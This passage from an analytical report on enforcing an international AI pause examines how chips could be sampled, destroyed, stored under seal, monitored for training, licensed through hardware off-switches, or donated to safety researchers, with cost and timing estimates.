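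The formula also assumes that each check is an independent draw. The alleged replicas in the New York case were whole servers, and a common type of server holds eight H100s. Suppose inspectors pick 38 servers and test all eight chips in each. If fakes come as complete servers, those 304 tests count as only 38 draws, and the chance of finding a fake when 1% of servers are fake is 32%. Testing one chip in each of 299 servers would give inspectors a much better chance.

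Sampling cannot detect chips that the owner never presents. An owner could hand over 990,000 real chips, keep 10,000 in another building and pass every test. Inspectors will notice that those 10,000 are missing if they are on the register; otherwise, someone has to find them by other means.

### What must be ruined

In an H100 as a data centre buys it, a piece of silicon called the processor die does the arithmetic, and adjacent stacks of high-bandwidth memory supply it with data. A package joins the die and memory and sits on a circuit board that delivers power. Network cards, cables and switches link the chips to each other.

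The die and the memory are the hardest parts for a rule-breaker to replace, because so few companies can make them. Both sit in a single package, which is mounted on a circuit board. Boards are much easier to make, so if a machine smashes the board but leaves the package intact, a skilled workshop may be able to mount the package on another one. To destroy the chip permanently, a machine has to break every die and every memory stack, which it can do in a single pass because they are in the same package.

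An owner who loses only a cluster's networking equipment can buy replacements. Destroying that equipment along with the processors would slow the rebuilding of the cluster, but the extra delay matters little once the processors are gone.

The MIRI draft would accept "rendering permanently inoperable" as an alternative to destruction. A software lock should not qualify, since whoever controls it can presumably remove it. Burning out circuits inside the chip might be permanent, but it would be much less convincing to a rival than breaking the chip into fragments, because the rival would need to be sure that the designers had left no way around the damage.

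Official standards for destroying electronics are of limited help because most were written to protect data. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), state that the concern is with the recorded data, not the equipment that holds it. They count a storage device as destroyed when nobody could recover its data with the best laboratory techniques and it can no longer store data. NIST's final *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, published in September 2025, likewise define sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible.

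An AI chip could meet such a standard and keep all its computing capacity. High-bandwidth memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so an owner could remove the secrets by unplugging the chip and erasing the small amount of permanent memory around it.

In other respects the data standards are stricter than chip destruction needs. The US National Security Agency's *Policy Manual 9-12* (2014) lists disintegration into particles of about 2 millimetres as one method for solid-state devices, including random-access memory, and the 2026 edition also covers solid-state storage. An H100's die has an area of about 8 square centimetres, so this method would reduce it to roughly 200 fragments, but a die broken into four would almost certainly never compute again. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against shredding for all but the least sensitive data because a small piece of dense storage can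 still hold something readable, but a fragment of a processor has no comparable value.

The older NSA advice recommends disintegrating solid-state devices in bulk together with other storage devices. Doing this would interfere with verifying the destruction of AI chips, because inspectors need to keep each batch separate to weigh what goes in and what comes out.

Military disposal rules are closer in purpose, since demilitarisation means removing what makes equipment useful as a weapon. The US Department of Defense's demilitarisation manual (2022) covers destruction methods and tools and includes model certificates. A treaty annex could borrow this approach and set a maximum fragment size for dies and memory stacks. Inspectors would then have to check the fragments as well as the machine that produced them. Chandramouli and Hibbard give the example of a shredder that works as intended but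 leaves pieces 50% larger than the organisation accepts, so the destruction doesn't count as complete.

### Speed and waste

If one shredder processed a module every ten seconds around the clock, it would shred 8,640 a day and a million in about four months, well within the 12 months that the MIRI draft gives a withdrawing state.

Removing the chips from the servers would take more labour. A million H100s fill 125,000 eight-chip servers. If opening each server and removing its modules took one hour of work, 100 technicians working eight hours a day would need 156 days. Many sites could do this in parallel, but each would need inspectors to watch, and trained inspectors may be the scarcest resource. Avellar and Grunewald describe even occasional on-site inspections of high-risk buyers as labour-intensive.

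Electronic waste is a smaller problem. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so a million chips with their complete servers would weigh roughly 16,000 tonnes, while the world discards tens of millions of tonnes of electronics a year. Most of that server weight is cases, power supplies and cooling parts, which the technical body could release for ordinary use.

Under the salvage rule, the technical body could safely let recyclers recover copper and gold from the shredded modules while still forbidding the removal of working components. Smelting would also finish the destruction. The larger fragments acceptable for processors would suit recyclers too, because very fine grinding tends to lose precious metal as dust.

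### Certificates and audits

The inspectors would complete a certificate for each destroyed chip and close its entry in the register. Chandramouli and Hibbard list what a certificate for sanitised storage should record, including the manufacturer, model and serial number, the sanitisation method and tool, the verification method, and the verifier's name, position and signature, with the date and place. American military disposal has used two signatures, one from a person who did or witnessed the work and one from a more senior person who witnessed it or inspected the residue. For a treaty between rivals, it would make more sense for each side's inspector to sign. They could attach the authentication test result, the transport seal numbers and the batch's weight before and after shredding.

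Even a perfect set of certificates shows only what happened to the chips that reached the destruction site. Chandramouli and Hibbard make the same point about storage devices. If an organisation loses track of devices before they reach the site, its certificates cannot show whether it has sanitised them all. Auditors therefore have to work from the register, checking that every chip on it has a certificate, is on its way to destruction or is still where the owner declared it.

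Auditors can test the last group with a method that Avellar and Grunewald propose for export controls. The auditors pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send in those chips. The short deadline makes it difficult to fetch a chip back from another country. After a partial destruction, auditors could check in the same way whether the chips that were supposed to remain are still there.

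Auditors should also check whether the serial numbers of chips that inspectors have certified as destroyed reappear in repair orders or working servers. If one does, either the certificate is false or somebody has copied the label. A signature from the chip's own key would usually show which.

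## Can chips be kept without being used to train new models?

If an owner keeps a chip instead of destroying it, inspectors have to verify repeatedly that nobody is using it to train models. This is easiest when the chip is switched off.

### Storage under seal

Chips that are powered off can't compute anything, so inspectors only have to confirm that the chips are still there and still off. They don't need to understand the owner's software or see its data. *The Closing Window* treats shutting chips off as a last resort for governments that don't trust any method of monitoring running chips. The owners would lose everything they earn by running existing models on those chips.

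Nuclear inspectors already use tools that could help check that stored chips stay idle. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) operates more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors, and keeps more than 23,000 seals in place, according to figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. A seal is a tag or loop that nobody can remove without leaving a trace. It could hold the door of an AI server rack shut, while a camera films the row and a meter records the power going into the hall. A thousand H100s running would draw more than a megawatt, which would stand out in a hall that should be using almost no power. Sixteen would draw about 20 kilowatts, which lights and ventilation might mask, so inspectors would need the seals and cameras as well.

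These devices can only raise an alarm, not physically stop anyone, so the alarm has to come quickly. 100,000 H100s can complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 12 days, so inspectors who visited once a month might arrive after it had finished. The cameras would have to send pictures continuously, and inspectors would have to treat a lost signal as a possible violation. Inspectors could also live near a large store. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already places two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

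The choice of custodian matters mostly for what happens after an alarm. If the owner keeps the chips, nobody has to move them, and a company that cheats would face its own government's police. If the government takes custody, the company can no longer cheat easily, but a foreign rival gains little because it worries about the government, not the company. An international body could employ the guards and hold the keys, but it could not resist soldiers sent by the host state. Where the chips are therefore matters more than who owns them. Chips in a third country would be out of reach of the government most tempted to use them, if both rivals trusted the host.

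### How long a restart would take

Nobody seems to have published a measured restart time for a large cluster after long storage, so any figure is an estimate. If the chips are still in their racks, operators have to restore power and cooling, replace failed parts and test the network. For 100,000 chips, this might take from a few days to two weeks.

Storing chips in a warehouse might delay their return to training by only a few weeks. In 2024, xAI began training at its new Memphis data centre 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to Nvidia. A hundred thousand H100s fill 12,500 eight-chip servers, or about 80 lorry loads. If each server took four hours of labour to unpack, mount, cable and test, 500 technicians working eight hours a day would need about two weeks. With transport and repairs, the whole restart might take three to five weeks.

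These times assume that a suitable building is already available. Without one, a rule-breaker would need at least four months, the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built. A custodian who wants a slow restart should therefore pay as much attention to the empty data centre as to the stored chips. Removing the building's electrical transformers and cooling equipment, or converting it to another use, could add more delay than removing the chips.

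### Letting the chips run finished models

Most proposals would let the chips run existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish inference from training. Some methods for doing this are closer to being usable than others.

| Method | What it can show | Works on existing chips? | Maturity in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals, cameras and visits | The chips are present and switched off | Yes | Usable now |
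| Narrow links between groups of chips | The groups cannot easily combine for a large training run | Yes, after recabling | Promising; needs trials against cheating |
| Measuring power and network traffic | Whether chips are working, and how hard | Yes | Usable for detecting activity; unreliable for identifying training |
| Rerunning declared work | Sampled work was what the operator declared | Yes | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
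| Added security processor | Which work a chip does and which chips it talks to | Yes, after a retrofit | In development |
| Licence check inside the chip | The chip still has permission to run | No | Published designs |
| Inference-only chip | The hardware is impractical for training | No | Products exist for small models |

All the methods for existing chips work better if the chips are in a limited number of declared sites. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach each site within, for instance, 12 hours of landing at an airport with scheduled international flights. States would also try to keep AI chips separate from ordinary servers, whose power use and traffic make the measurements harder to interpret. Gathering the chips does not reveal what they compute, but Scher and colleagues consider it the only feasible option at present short of destroying them all,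 because the security built into current chips is too weak for remote monitoring.

Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips is the most promising restriction on work that inspectors can't see. Scher and Thiergart describe, for example, a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to the outside. A language model's input and output text takes up little space. If the group generated 100,000 tokens (short pieces of words) per second at four bytes each, it would need about 3 megabits per second, so inspectors could set the limit at 10 megabits per second.

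Training a model across several groups of chips needs far more bandwidth. For a model with 500 billion parameters, each group would have to send out about a terabyte of adjustments after every step, which takes nine days at 10 megabits per second. A run of 100,000 steps would take some 2,500 years. Scher and Thiergart think operators could probably set up such bandwidth limits with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

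The margin shrinks quickly if developers learn to train with less communication. If the groups exchanged adjustments only once every 500 steps and compressed them tenfold, the communication for the same run would take about six months. This is one reason the MIRI draft would ban research into distributed training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks, also suits slow connections better than ordinary training, because most of the computation can go into generating the attempts and the groups have to pass on only text.

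Each group can also train a model by itself. By the earlier training-time formula, 128 H100s would need 25 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but only three months to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP and nine days to reach its limit for further training of older models. A group of 16 would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but it has only 1.28 terabytes of memory, barely enough to hold the parameters of the largest open models. Slow links between groups can therefore block a new frontier run, but inspectors need something else to enforce the draft's much lower thresholds.

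### Checking the work itself

Power meters show whether chips are busy, but Scher and Thiergart think it would probably be difficult to tell training from inference by power use alone if a well-resourced state were trying to hide the training. The state could slow a training run or mix it with other work until the readings looked normal. Inspectors would do better if the operator gave them temporary access to its code, because they could record what each kind of work looks like on that equipment.

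Another method is to account for the chips' time. The operator records everything its chips do, inspectors verify the record, and the operator shows that too little unexplained chip time remains for a forbidden training run. The lower the compute limit, the more complete the record must be. A site with 100,000 H100s has 3 million chip-days in a 30-day month, and a 10^26 FLOP run takes 1.17 million of them, or 39%. An operator who can account for two-thirds of the chip-days has ruled out such a run that month. A 10^24 FLOP run takes only 0.4% of the chip-days, so the operator must account for almost all of them to rule it out.

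Inspectors can test the record by rerunning parts of it. The operator would store the questions that users sent, a fingerprint of the model and the answers it produced. The inspectors would pick entries at random, run the same model on the same questions and compare the answers, allowing for small rounding differences between chips. If 0.4% of the month's chip time had gone to training but been recorded as inference, checking only about 770 randomly chosen chip-hours would give them a 95% chance of including some of it. The data contains trade secrets and private conversations, so the reruns have to take place in a data centre that both governments trust not to leak them.

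Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that most verification methods needed years of development, and this is still partly true. Fithian told Nautilus in late 2026 that the tools would probably take some time to become really solid. He also argued that they don't have to be perfect, because anyone trying to advance the frontier would have to divert more than 100,000 chips for months while pretending to use them for something else. This argument is strong for a new frontier run but weaker for further training of an existing model, which needs far fewer chips.

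People can make up for some of the missing technology. AI Frontiers proposes putting inspectors inside the AI companies, in reply to sceptics who think a slowdown needs futuristic, cheat-proof devices. Employees would know about a large training run even if a power meter did not reveal it. Scher and Thiergart likewise expect that greater physical access can often substitute for unfinished technology. But this access depends on the host government's permission, which it can withdraw when it decides to break the agreement.

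### Licences and off-switches

A licence requirement built into the hardware would still apply after inspectors had left. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a chip could check its licence. A security block inside the chip generates a random number, and a licensing authority signs it with a secret key. The block then checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has built permanently into the circuit. The number is different each time, so the owner can't reuse an old licence. Software updates can't replace the public key because it is part of the circuit.

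The design's calculations assume a thousand such blocks on each chip, presumably so that an attacker cannot free the chip by defeating just one. They also assume that each block receives two licences a day, so a government that threw out the inspectors would have about 12 hours before its chips stopped. This is a large improvement on seals, which leave the chips fully usable after the alarm. The weak point is now the secret key, because anyone who stole it could license every chip, and if the authority lost it, every chip would stop for good.

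Existing chips don't have these circuits and would need added hardware. One proposal is the *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee*, or FlexHEG, a security processor that would sit next to an AI chip, inspect its memory and control which other chips it can communicate with. A tamper-proof enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tried to open it. According to the *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), anyone could audit the design, and several governments could jointly set and update the rules it enforces, including limits on the size of training runs.

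Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress towards such mechanisms. They expected development to take two to five years, although they thought a retrofit might take only one to two years if the chips were already being tracked. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses possible attacks and open research questions for each mechanism it covers.

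Engineers have started to test some of the components in simulation. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, modelled controls that slow an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre GPU, by restricting its internal memory. Cutting one cache to an eighth of its capacity slowed prompt processing by up to 80% and had almost no effect on the writing of answers. Training, like prompt processing, multiplies large blocks of numbers, so a control like this might slow training more than it slows a chatbot, but Ma and Forzani tested only inference. Even if training slowed by 80%, a 12-day run would still finish in 60 days. They also assume that nobody can alter the hardware, which is a strong assumption when a state owns the chip.

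Cloud companies already have simpler off-switches. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have partial procedures for limiting or suspending a customer's access or for retiring a model. These procedures help against a dangerous customer, but they give a rival government no assurance because the company controls them and answers to its own government.

### The hardwired pause

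Eichengreen, Fithian, Holliday and more than twenty colleagues from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause" in a working paper in early October 2026. The plan would replace chips that can train models with inference-only chips, which would have the restriction built in. Holliday told Nautilus that these chips restrict certain operations needed for training and specialise in those needed for inference. Even a large number of them would not be practically useful for training a new model, whether a person or an AI system tried. Designers could also make the chips run only models that had passed safety standards.

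The most restrictive version builds a single model into the chip. *Hardwired*, an article about the Toronto start-up Taalas, describes an existing chip of this kind, the HC1, which has the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, etched permanently into the silicon. The HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, and draws about 200 watts. It doesn't need the high-bandwidth memory that ordinary AI chips depend on. An owner can adjust the model slightly, through a small area of rewritable memory, but cannot replace it.

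At eight billion parameters per chip, a frontier model with a trillion parameters would need 125 chips working together. Until now there has been little reason to build a frontier model permanently into chips, because a better one soon replaces it. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday point out in Mint that a pause would change this, since an approved model would stay in use for years. But if researchers found a serious flaw in the model after a million chips had left the factory, fixing it might mean replacing the chips.

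Inference-only chips would spare inspectors much of the work of distinguishing training from inference, but only once they had replaced the old chips. Replacing them would take more than a year at current output, and engineers must first design the new chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of about four years for new chips with built-in monitoring. In the meantime, Fithian says, governments would have to find and register the vast majority of existing chips and verify that their owners don't train with them. *AI breakout time*, a 2026 LessWrong post, also stresses this need, although it argues that new production is easier to control. The sale of a $400 million lithography machine is far easier to trace than that of a $40,000 chip.

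Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday write that owners would phase out the old chips so that nobody could use them in a renewed race, but they do not say whether the chips would be destroyed or stored. If the chips were stored, a government could use them to resume training within weeks. The planned ten-year pause would then depend on seals and guards, the kind of monitoring that the new hardware is meant to make less necessary. Destroying the old chips fits the plan better, at least once enough inference-only chips are in service.

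The plan would send old chips to scientific preserves, and the risk from each preserve would depend partly on its size. If its host seized it, a preserve with 10,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in 117 days, while one with 1,000 would need more than three years. Several small preserves in different countries would be safer than one big one, but they would rule out the largest experiments.

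Inference-only chips do little to reduce the dangers of inference itself. Developers can make some models more capable by letting them compute for longer before they answer. *The Closing Window* argues that if this became dangerous, governments might have to monitor inference as well. Models running on approved chips could also invent better training methods, which could then be used by anyone who still had a hidden cluster, or more widely once the pause ended. For this reason, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* treats the capacities to restrict training, inference and later modification as separate. A hardwired pause provides strong control of training and modification, but its control of inference depends on how well the approved models are chosen.

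Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday acknowledge other weaknesses. The United States and China would both have to want the pause and stay patient for years, and inspectors would have to monitor chip factories strictly. Today's frontier developers could also become privileged monopolists, since nobody could train a competing model.

### Leaving the agreement

A state that keeps its chips can leave the agreement and use them. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date, but it lets a state withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. This is standard treaty language, also found in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft's 12-month notice period is ordinary too, since that convention requires 90 days and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year. The draft also requires a withdrawing state to send its chips abroad or disable them, which is unusual.

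During the notice period, the departing state would have to help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues reason that one country's departure could set off a race and that a state outside the agreement should have no right to AI infrastructure. The draft allows force as a last resort, even against a state that has left.

The year of notice helps only if the chips are under control from the start, because a state with 100,000 H100s could complete 31 training runs of 10^26 FLOP in that time. The draft does not require a departing state to switch its chips off on the first day, though inspectors could order this if they could no longer verify how the state used them. The Executive Council, which approves the chips' new custodian, starts with only the United States and China, and both must agree to its decisions. If one of them wanted to leave,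 it could presumably veto every custodian the other proposed, so the rule looks more useful against smaller states. Even against them, it depends on the other members' willingness to enforce it, as North Korea's departure from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed.

Scher and colleagues mention three stronger arrangements, which they left out of the draft to keep its deterrents to a minimum. In one, the United States and China would install off-switches in each other's clusters, so that either could permanently disable the other's chips. Using the switches would remove the threat within minutes of a violation. But they would also give each country a weapon against the other's economy, and a hacker who gained control of one could do the same damage. Both governments would need great confidence in the switches before connecting them to chips that hospitals, banks and armies rely on.

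Licences that need several countries' approval are gentler. If China withdrew, the United States would stop signing them, and China's chips would stop working when their last licences ran out. The chips could start again if the two sides settled the dispute. However, one country could also blackmail the other by withholding licences in an unrelated dispute. Governments could reduce this risk by making licences last for weeks instead of hours, but 100,000 H100s can complete a large training run in 12 days, so the run could finish before the licences expired.

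The third arrangement is to put important AI infrastructure in other countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner left the agreement. Owners could keep using the chips over the internet. Electricity limits how many running chips a country can host. If all 40 million H100-equivalents drew as much power as H100s, they would need nearly 50 gigawatts, about what France consumes on average. Newer chips need less power for the same work, but a host country could still run only part of the world's active chips. It could much more easily store a large number of chips that are switched off.

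### Is it good that storage can be undone?

A pause might turn out to be a mistake. Researchers might find a reliable way to make AI safe sooner than expected, or a country might urgently need computing power to defend itself against cyberattacks. The country could get stored chips back within weeks, but if they had been scrapped, it would have to wait for factories to make new ones. At the mid-2025 price of an H100, the world's 40 million H100-equivalents would cost $1.2 trillion to replace, though newer chips are probably cheaper for the same capacity.

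With ordinary storage, a government that wants to cheat could restart its chips in the same few weeks, and by the same steps, as a government with good reasons to restart. Making a legitimate restart faster would therefore also make breakout faster. Iran's stored centrifuges raised this problem in the nuclear case.

Under joint control, a restart needs signatures from both the United States and China, or the chips are held in a third country that releases them only at the request of both. The two governments can then reverse the pause quickly together, but it is harder for either to do so alone. Destroying the chips slows a joint restart as much as a unilateral one. Joint control is therefore better than destruction for a pause that may need correcting, but only if it holds against a government prepared to use force. A third-country warehouse can probably meet this condition already. Licences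 might meet it later, once the hardware exists and has survived serious attempts to break it. Chips in the owner's racks, behind seals and cameras, clearly don't.

Joint control can also fail by prolonging a pause that has become harmful. One government may refuse to end the pause because its rival would gain more from the restart. A state that expects this will hesitate to give up sole control of its chips. It may prefer that both sides' chips be destroyed, since destruction at least gives the rival no veto over its future.

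### Does ageing do the destroying?

Owners normally replace AI chips after a few years, so chips kept in storage would lose their resale value over time. That would not necessarily make them less dangerous, so long storage is not equivalent to destruction.

Physical decay is slow. At the replacement rate of the American supercomputing centre mentioned earlier, 96% of stored chips would still work after ten years. Chips in a damp or badly maintained warehouse might fail more often, but even if a tenth failed every year, about 350,000 out of a million H100s would still work after a decade. Those could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in just over three days.

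If new chips doubled in speed every two years, an H100 stored for ten years would be 1/32 as fast as a new chip, and its owner would probably prefer to buy new ones. But a rule-breaker could still use the old chip, which would do as many operations per second as before. It would use more electricity than a new chip for the same work, but this would hardly be an obstacle, since running 100,000 H100s for 12 days takes about 35,000 megawatt-hours, which costs less than $3 million at $80 per megawatt-hour.

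Stored chips become more dangerous over time as algorithms improve. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, as Gan summarises it, the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. If training efficiency tripled in each of those five years, 1,000 stored H100s could do in five days what would have taken them more than three years at the start. A ban on algorithmic research would slow this down, but it would have to be almost perfect for ordinary wear to reduce the chips' capability faster than better algorithms increased it.

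If governments also stop the development of better chips, as the MIRI draft would, the stored chips will remain among the best available. Their owners would have good reason to want them back when the pause ended, and a rule-breaker would have just as much reason to seize them. If chip development continues, the stored chips matter less, but only because newer, faster chips are then the main danger.

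Other things in a data centre may age faster than the processors. Cooling pumps, power supplies and cables wear out, software falls out of date, and technicians who know the equipment find other jobs. A government could use this by refusing to store spare parts and limiting the production of new ones. That would delay reuse somewhat, but a determined state can repair pumps and write software much more easily than it can build a chip factory. If the aim is for the chips to be gone after ten years, somebody has to destroy them. A treaty could schedule their destruction in stages, with a decision before each on whether the pause still makes sense.

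## Would giving chips to safety organisations reduce risk?

Surplus chips don't make AI safer while they are stored in a sealed warehouse. Most supporters of a pause want researchers to use the time to learn how to control advanced AI, and some of that research needs many chips. Safety organisations could start on it at once if they received the surplus chips.

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a joint American and Chinese slowdown, relies on this idea. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of one year. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates the chance of a great future at 20% without a slowdown, 50% with a ten-year slowdown that caps everyone's computing power, including that of safety researchers, and 95% with a well-run Plan A. These are the guesses of one Plan A author.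 The two slowdowns also differ in much more than their treatment of safety research, so the 45-point gap between them doesn't measure the value of giving researchers chips.

The post bases its guesses on the view that the length of a slowdown matters less than how much relevant research is done during it. Solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, might take hundreds or thousands of years of work at human speed. Large numbers of AI agents might do that work much faster, but they need chips to run on. Spare chips would also let developers accept a "safety tax", the loss of efficiency from choosing a safer design, such as a model that reasons in words people can read.

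Chip owners might also agree to donate chips that they would refuse to destroy. They lose the chips either way, but 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion in mid-2025, and a board could more easily justify that loss to shareholders if the chips served a public purpose. Nobody seems to have asked owners which they would prefer.

While working at OpenAI, Dario Amodei pushed for a "merge and assist" clause, according to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation. If a rival came closer to building human-level AI safely, OpenAI would have to stop competing and donate its resources to that rival. As Microsoft's 2019 investment closed, Amodei found that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger. A founder's willingness to give chips away is therefore of little use unless the investors agree.

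### How much computing do safety researchers use?

Nobody appears to have published a total for the computing power available to researchers outside the companies, but they clearly have little. In a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers, a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). The British government announced that its Alignment Project, a fund for safety research, offers up to £5 million in cloud credits for experiments that academics could not normally afford. At an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, that would pay for about 300 chips for a year.

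More chips would not help every safety organisation. In a survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, academics reported using about as much hardware as researchers in industry, and most did not name computing as a major reason to leave for a company. Heavy users of computing worried about it most. The need for chips probably varies in the same way among safety researchers, since a theorist needs almost none and a group that trains its own models needs many.

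In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model behaves worse if its training data contains many descriptions of AI behaving badly. They could not test this on a finished model, because the question was about what happens while a model first learns. Instead, they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying how much of this material each one saw. Adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI cut the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, and some of the effect survived later training.

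Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so training a model of this size on 500 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. One H100 would need 240 days at the speed assumed earlier. A researcher with four H100s would need two months to train one model, and a useful experiment compares several. With 100 H100s, each model would take two and a half days.

With 100,000 chips, researchers could train more than 400 such models a day, far more than they would have good experiments for. A gift of 10,000 chips could give 100 research groups 100 chips each, 25 times as many as the typical academic in the survey has. The next 90,000 would add much less, unless the recipients used them to run AI agents. At eight chips per copy, 100,000 chips could run 12,500 copies of a large model working on safety around the clock. The case for a very large transfer therefore depends on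 whether such agents can do safety research that people can trust.

Researchers also need enough chips to check what companies say about their models. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) warns that groups without industrial-scale computing can study smaller models but may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about the most advanced ones. Chips would only partly solve this problem, because the groups also need access to the companies' models.

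### The cost of running 100,000 chips

Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer run by the University of Bristol, can be used to estimate roughly what a recipient would have to pay. It has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each containing an H100, and a 5-megawatt grid connection, according to Enlit. That is 0.92 kilowatts per chip for the whole installation, including cooling. Rounding up to 1 kilowatt per chip, 100,000 chips would draw 100 megawatts.

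Isambard-AI cost £225 million (about $300 million) to build and will cost roughly £75 million to run over five years, according to TechFinitive's *Six Isambard-AI supercomputer facts you need to know*. The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* reports that the chips are worth around £25,000 each and that the centre has about 35 staff. The table scales these figures up.

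| Yearly cost for 100,000 chips | Estimate | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, including cooling | $70 million | 876,000 megawatt-hours at 8 cents per kWh |
| Staff | $130 million | The same number of people per chip as in Bristol, at $200,000 each |
| Replacement chips | $14 million | 0.45% fail each year, at $30,000 each |
| Building, network and storage | $220 million | Isambard-AI's construction cost without the chips, spread over ten years |
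| Total | about $430 million | |

The true cost could be lower, because a large site should need fewer people per chip and a donor might hand over the building and network along with the chips. It could also be higher. A less efficient site might use 1.4 kilowatts per chip, which would raise the electricity bill to nearly $100 million. Scaling up Isambard-AI's running costs gives about $370 million a year before any spending on a building, compared with $214 million for the first three rows of the table. British electricity prices and the machine's small size probably explain much of the difference.

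Safety organisations don't have this kind of money. The UK's AI Security Institute says the Alignment Project, which it set up, has £27 million in total for research. That would run 100,000 chips for about a month. A frontier developer could easily afford the expense. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, or $430 million every four days.

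Running the chips for ten years would cost $4.3 billion, more than their original price. Donating chips without money would therefore burden most recipients, and the easiest way for them to pay the running costs would be to rent some of the chips out. At the same cost per chip, running 10,000 chips would cost about $43 million a year, which a government or a few large donors could provide.

### Who could take them?

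A recipient needs a mission that keeps it working on safety, enough security to stop theft, independence from the companies it studies, and people who can run the hardware. No existing type of organisation has all four. The judgements in the table are general, and individual organisations differ.

| Recipient | Mission | Security | Independence | Ability to run the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit laboratory | Its charter can restrict it to safety | Usually weak against a state's hackers | Depends on its donors | Small clusters only |
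| University | Safety competes with all other science | Many users and an open culture | Strong, with freedom to publish | Shown at about 5,000 chips |
| Government safety institute | Narrow, but ministers can change it | Can draw on the state's security agencies | Depends on its government | Needs a computing centre as host |
| Closing company's safety staff | Strong while the staff control the work | Company defences, if someone maintains them | Weak if the old managers or investors stay in charge | Good if the engineers also stay |
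| International project | Members would set it by agreement | Its members might spy on each other | No single government controls it | Would have to start from nothing |

Bristol's experience shows that a university can run thousands of AI chips. Its team grew from nothing to 35 people in two years, and the machine took 18 months from commissioning to completion, instead of the usual three to five years. But most of the machine's work is unrelated to AI safety. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes ten projects, of which two are about AI safety, while others aim to detect heart disease in people or lameness in cows. A donor who wanted donated chips used for safety would have to make that a condition of the gift.

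Publicly owned chips can still reach AI developers. Britain's public AI computing programme also serves start-ups. In three months, start-ups submitted more than 200 applications for over 67 million chip-hours, and some of the founders were building frontier models, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). The Isambard-AI supercomputer would need about 17 months to supply that many hours if it did nothing else.

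A government safety institute has a narrower purpose. Britain has promised its AI Security Institute dedicated access to public computing, but the institute's research fund relies partly on companies whose models the institute tests. OpenAI is giving £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund's £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and Amazon supplies the cloud credits. Owning chips would make such an institute less dependent on the industry, but it would still depend on its government.

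An international project might be the only recipient that both the United States and China would trust with a large cluster. No such project exists, and even if governments founded one quickly, the chips would have to stay in storage until it had a site, staff and rules that its members accepted. For a few thousand chips, the most practical choice is probably a government institute with a university running the machine, because that arrangement already works in Britain.

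### What became of OpenAI's 20%

A closing company's own safety staff know its models and could start work the next day. But as long as the old management decides who gets the chips, safety researchers may not get many.

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI smarter than humans, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing six people familiar with the team, that it never received anything close to this. Executives routinely rejected its requests for extra GPUs. OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%, or whether most of it might come only in the fourth year. In May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned, the company disbanded it and reassigned the roughly 25 remaining staff. Tech Brew's summary of the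 New Yorker's findings puts the team's share at 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

The promise covered only the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, so even if OpenAI had kept it, the promised amount would have become a smaller share of the company's total. OpenAI's spending on computing now triples each year, according to Epoch AI. If a company's capacity grows that fast, 20% of its current capacity will be only 0.7% of its capacity three years later.

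A contract for a share of current capacity, measured in chip-hours and with an outsider checking the records, would better protect a safety team. Better still, the company could transfer the chips to a separate body that its managers do not control. A pledge could also be much larger than OpenAI's. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

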